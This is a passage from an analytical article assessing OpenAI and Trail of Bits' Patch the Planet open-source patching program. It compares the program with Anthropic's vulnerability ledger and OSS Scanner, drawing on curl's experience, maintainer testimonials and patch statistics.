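By OpenAI's figures, the share of patches that maintainers had accepted rose from about half to more than two-thirds, while the number of issues without a patch doubled. OpenAI had promised that the program would "reduce that burden, not add to it", and had argued that patching was now the bottleneck. The totals support that argument, since even a well-funded team with the newest models found bugs much faster than it fixed them. They give less support to the promise, because a list of unfixed bugs is itself a burden. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that a growing list of possible security problems outside the team's control "takes a mental toll".

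The figure of 1,376 may make the backlog look worse than it is. Go's maintainers had asked for reports without patches, so Trail of Bits never meant to patch some of these issues. One maintainer quoted on the program page mentions "hundreds of actionable bug reports", so a few projects may account for much of the backlog.

The count also has no category for rejected patches or false alarms. Accepted and open patches add up exactly to the number written, and issues with and without patches add up exactly to the total. Yet curl found a few false positives among the issues it received, so Trail of Bits must either remove such cases from the total or leave them among the issues awaiting a patch. The 70 percent is therefore the share of patches accepted so far, and it may not reflect every refusal. Trail of Bits labels the unpatched issues "reported + confirmed", while OpenAI calls all the issues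 findings "surfaced for validation", which suggests that some still need checking.

### Whether it lasted and grew

TechCrunch questioned on launch day whether the program would last or grow, and that question is now partly settled. The engineers worked on 19 projects in the first week, and five months later the program covered 72 codebases. A project can have more than one codebase, so the number of projects may have grown less than these figures suggest, but the growth is still substantial.

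In the autumn, Trail of Bits also released two add-ons for AI agents, one for writing patches and one for checking that a patch breaks nothing else. By early December it was using Codex for backporting, which means adapting a fix to older versions that people still run, and said this had cut the time per fix from days to hours. Madelyn Olson helps maintain the database Valkey, one of the projects from the first week. She wrote that her team used to spend hours on backporting before building its own AI agent.

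The program probably became smaller and steadier after the opening sprint, in which 25 engineers took part. It added 53 codebases in the 19 weeks after the launch. If each had received the standard week from one engineer, the work would have kept fewer than three engineers busy at a time. The true number must be higher, because engineers also had to write patches after their visits, and the work on PHP went on for two months. The program depends on OpenAI's continued funding.

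### The comparison with Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the vulnerabilities that its models find in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has reviewed it several times. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that his latest review found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. OpenAI had 458 accepted patches for 1,885 issues, which makes Anthropic look much worse at getting flaws fixed.

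But 217 is the lowest available count. On the same date, November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 projects and 629 patched, or about 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, compared the two sets of numbers and found that the 217 are those of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, but that figure has the same weakness. Garrity had himself noted in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked 202 as fixed. Over the next two months, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. Garrity suspected that people at Anthropic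 were not checking the ledger properly. This is a fair complaint about record-keeping, but it is also a reason not to use the ledger's status column to measure how much maintainers have fixed.

Poireault added an error by writing that the 4,866 reported flaws were almost 13 percent of 5,276 validated ones. They are 92 percent of the 5,276 and almost 13 percent of all 37,966 findings, most of which nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed. He also called the 5,276 validated, although Anthropic had sent many of them to maintainers without an independent check.

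Even with the better figure of 629, the two programs count different things. Anthropic counts vulnerabilities, while Trail of Bits counts "issues", which seem to be a broader category. At curl, they included ordinary bugs and unclear documentation, which can be easier to fix. Trail of Bits also writes many of the patches itself and counts a fix once a maintainer merges it. Anthropic mostly sends reports and waits for maintainers to release a fix, which it counts even if they never replied to the report.

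The maintainers' situations also differ. Those in Patch the Planet applied to take part and talked with an engineer about what they wanted. Anthropic approached more than nine times as many projects, and many presumably received reports they had not asked for. External security firms had vetted only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything, and warned that these might contain false positives. The ledger also grew by 4,613 entries between September and November, so maintainers had had little time to deal with many of the reports.

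The remaining difference is that OpenAI sends an engineer for a week, while Anthropic sends a report. By November Patch the Planet had between six and seven accepted fixes per codebase and Anthropic had about one per project, which is roughly what one would expect from that difference. Anthropic had more fixes in total, spread over many more projects. Neither company has published what a fix costs it, so it is unclear which approach protects more people for the money.

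Anthropic has run into the same shortage of people. In October, it announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects whose maintainers sign up. The maintainers then do more of the sorting themselves, work that OpenAI pays Trail of Bits to do.

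KIberblick's publisher runs its own small vulnerability search and checks every finding before reporting it. It says projects have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. The publisher has an interest in promoting this method, but the result fits the idea that maintainers fix more when they receive fewer and better reports.

### The testimonials

Trail of Bits published nine comments from maintainers on its program page. The most striking came from a maintainer whose project had been through a security audit the year before and had since received reports from "countless people" running AI audits. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days. The maintainer rated its reports above any others the project had received that year because they included a working demonstration, a clear explanation and an accurate account of the impact.

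Another maintainer was glad to hand over triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. The search found several real security bugs in obscure parts of the code, including some that multiple audits and an extensive search with language models had missed. A third said that the findings were all correct and came with patches that needed only minor changes. This maintainer wrote that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about the project's security model, meaning what the software is and isn't meant to protect against.

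These comments are specific enough to be useful. Maintainers praised the initial conversation about where to look, the realistic severity ratings and the short, clear reports, which suggests that the engineers mattered as much as the models. A company that bought access to the models alone might not get the same results.

But Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, and firms don't usually publish complaints from clients. The nine comments, from a program covering 72 codebases, show what satisfied maintainers liked but not how many were satisfied. Some maintainers also knew the firm well. In 2025 its engineers had contributed to pyca's cryptography library, PyPI and Sigstore, which all took part in the first week. Those projects' maintainers therefore had reasons to trust the firm that maintainers new to it did not.

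Two of the comments suggest that a successful visit leaves maintainers with work to do. One maintainer praised the engineer and the findings but expected that it would "take us a while to get through them all". The other comment was the one about hundreds of bug reports, many, though evidently not all, with proposed fixes.

### Stenberg's account of the week at curl

Stenberg's verdict is especially credible because he has long criticized bad AI reports in public and wrote about the work on curl in his own weekly email, ten days before OpenAI announced the program. In Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, he reported that a Trail of Bits engineer had spent a week on curl's code and produced a list of 22 issues. The curl team treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. The rest were bugs to fix, documentation to clarify and "a few false positives".

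He said only that the visit "gave us a little more to work on", without praising or criticizing it. The false positives seem inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that engineers reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it, though the engineer may have presented some of them as questions. One vulnerability in 22 issues isn't necessarily a poor result, because the engineer may not have claimed that all 22 were vulnerabilities. New vulnerabilities are also unusually hard to find in curl because so many people look for them, and the project was already using Codex Security and several other AI tools.

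In November curl received a second batch of AI findings that makes a useful comparison, this time from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, described an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. After several days' work, the maintainers reached a verdict on each:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

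The scanner thus led to more confirmed vulnerabilities than the engineer's week, even though curl had by then become stricter about what it counts as one. But the scanner benefited from five more months of progress in AI, and the maintainers had to sort its findings themselves. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He thought the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

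Poireault and VulnCheck both cited an earlier tally as evidence against Anthropic. In that tally, curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg's final count is more favorable to Anthropic, because 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real problem of some kind.

### Severity

A count of accepted patches doesn't show how much danger they removed. Neither company breaks down its totals by severity, and the first week's merged changes included new features and tests. The maintainers' severity ratings would be more informative than the models'. Garrity found that, among the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Trail of Bits' corrected ratings for most of the 2,055 issues aren't public.

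Attackers seem to use few of the vulnerabilities that AI finds. VulnCheck tracked 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. The low number could mean that most such fixes protect nobody in practice, but it could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them.

### Maintainers' time

Nobody has published a measurement of how many hours maintainers saved. The testimonials make it plausible that maintainers saved time when they received accurate reports with patches, and aiohttp's maintainers fixed eight flaws quickly even though they wrote the patches themselves. But each issue takes time to read, discuss and test, even when an expert has prepared it. Maintainers who would otherwise never have heard of a minor bug may end up with more work, but also safer software.

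The overall load at curl did not fall. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. He wrote that they felt relieved within days. By October the heavy volume of reports had returned, and he described all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. From October 26, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that more volunteers could help, even though this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

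One engineer working for a week in June could hardly have prevented this. Stenberg counted hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. He found this volume of good reports much harder to handle than the earlier slop.

### What others would have found anyway

Trail of Bits was one of many groups searching the same code. Another security company, Aisle, reported six of the record 18 vulnerabilities that curl published in its June release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. They included the oldest flaw yet reported in curl, which was more than 25 years old. In September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported the worst curl vulnerability in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. If that flaw was already in the code in June, the Trail of Bits engineer missed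 it.

Projects can also look for bugs themselves. In *Security Learnings from the Open Source Front Line*, Olson (2026) described a setup at Valkey in which one model generates reports of possible bugs and a second generates arguments against them. A person sees a report only if it comes with a crash that anyone can reproduce. The setup had found 34 real bugs, one serious enough for its own CVE. Olson also works for AWS, and few volunteer projects have an engineer from a large cloud company to build such a system.

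Anthropic's ledger contains more direct evidence of overlap. In September Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November the number of entries marked as duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600. Others would surely have patched or reported some of Patch the Planet's findings first if the engineers had waited. They were least likely to find the bugs that several audits and an earlier AI search had missed, although a newer model might have found those too.

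Finding a flaw sooner still helps if maintainers can fix it before an attacker discovers it, but someone has to write the fix. In 2025, before the program existed, Trail of Bits engineers contributed more than 375 merged pull requests to over 90 open-source projects, or about 31 a month. Patch the Planet had 472 patches accepted in about five months, or around 94 a month. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the 2025 total covers all kinds of contributions and the later one may include fixes that maintainers wrote. But they suggest that OpenAI's money and models enabled Trail of Bits to do a good deal of work it would not otherwise have done.
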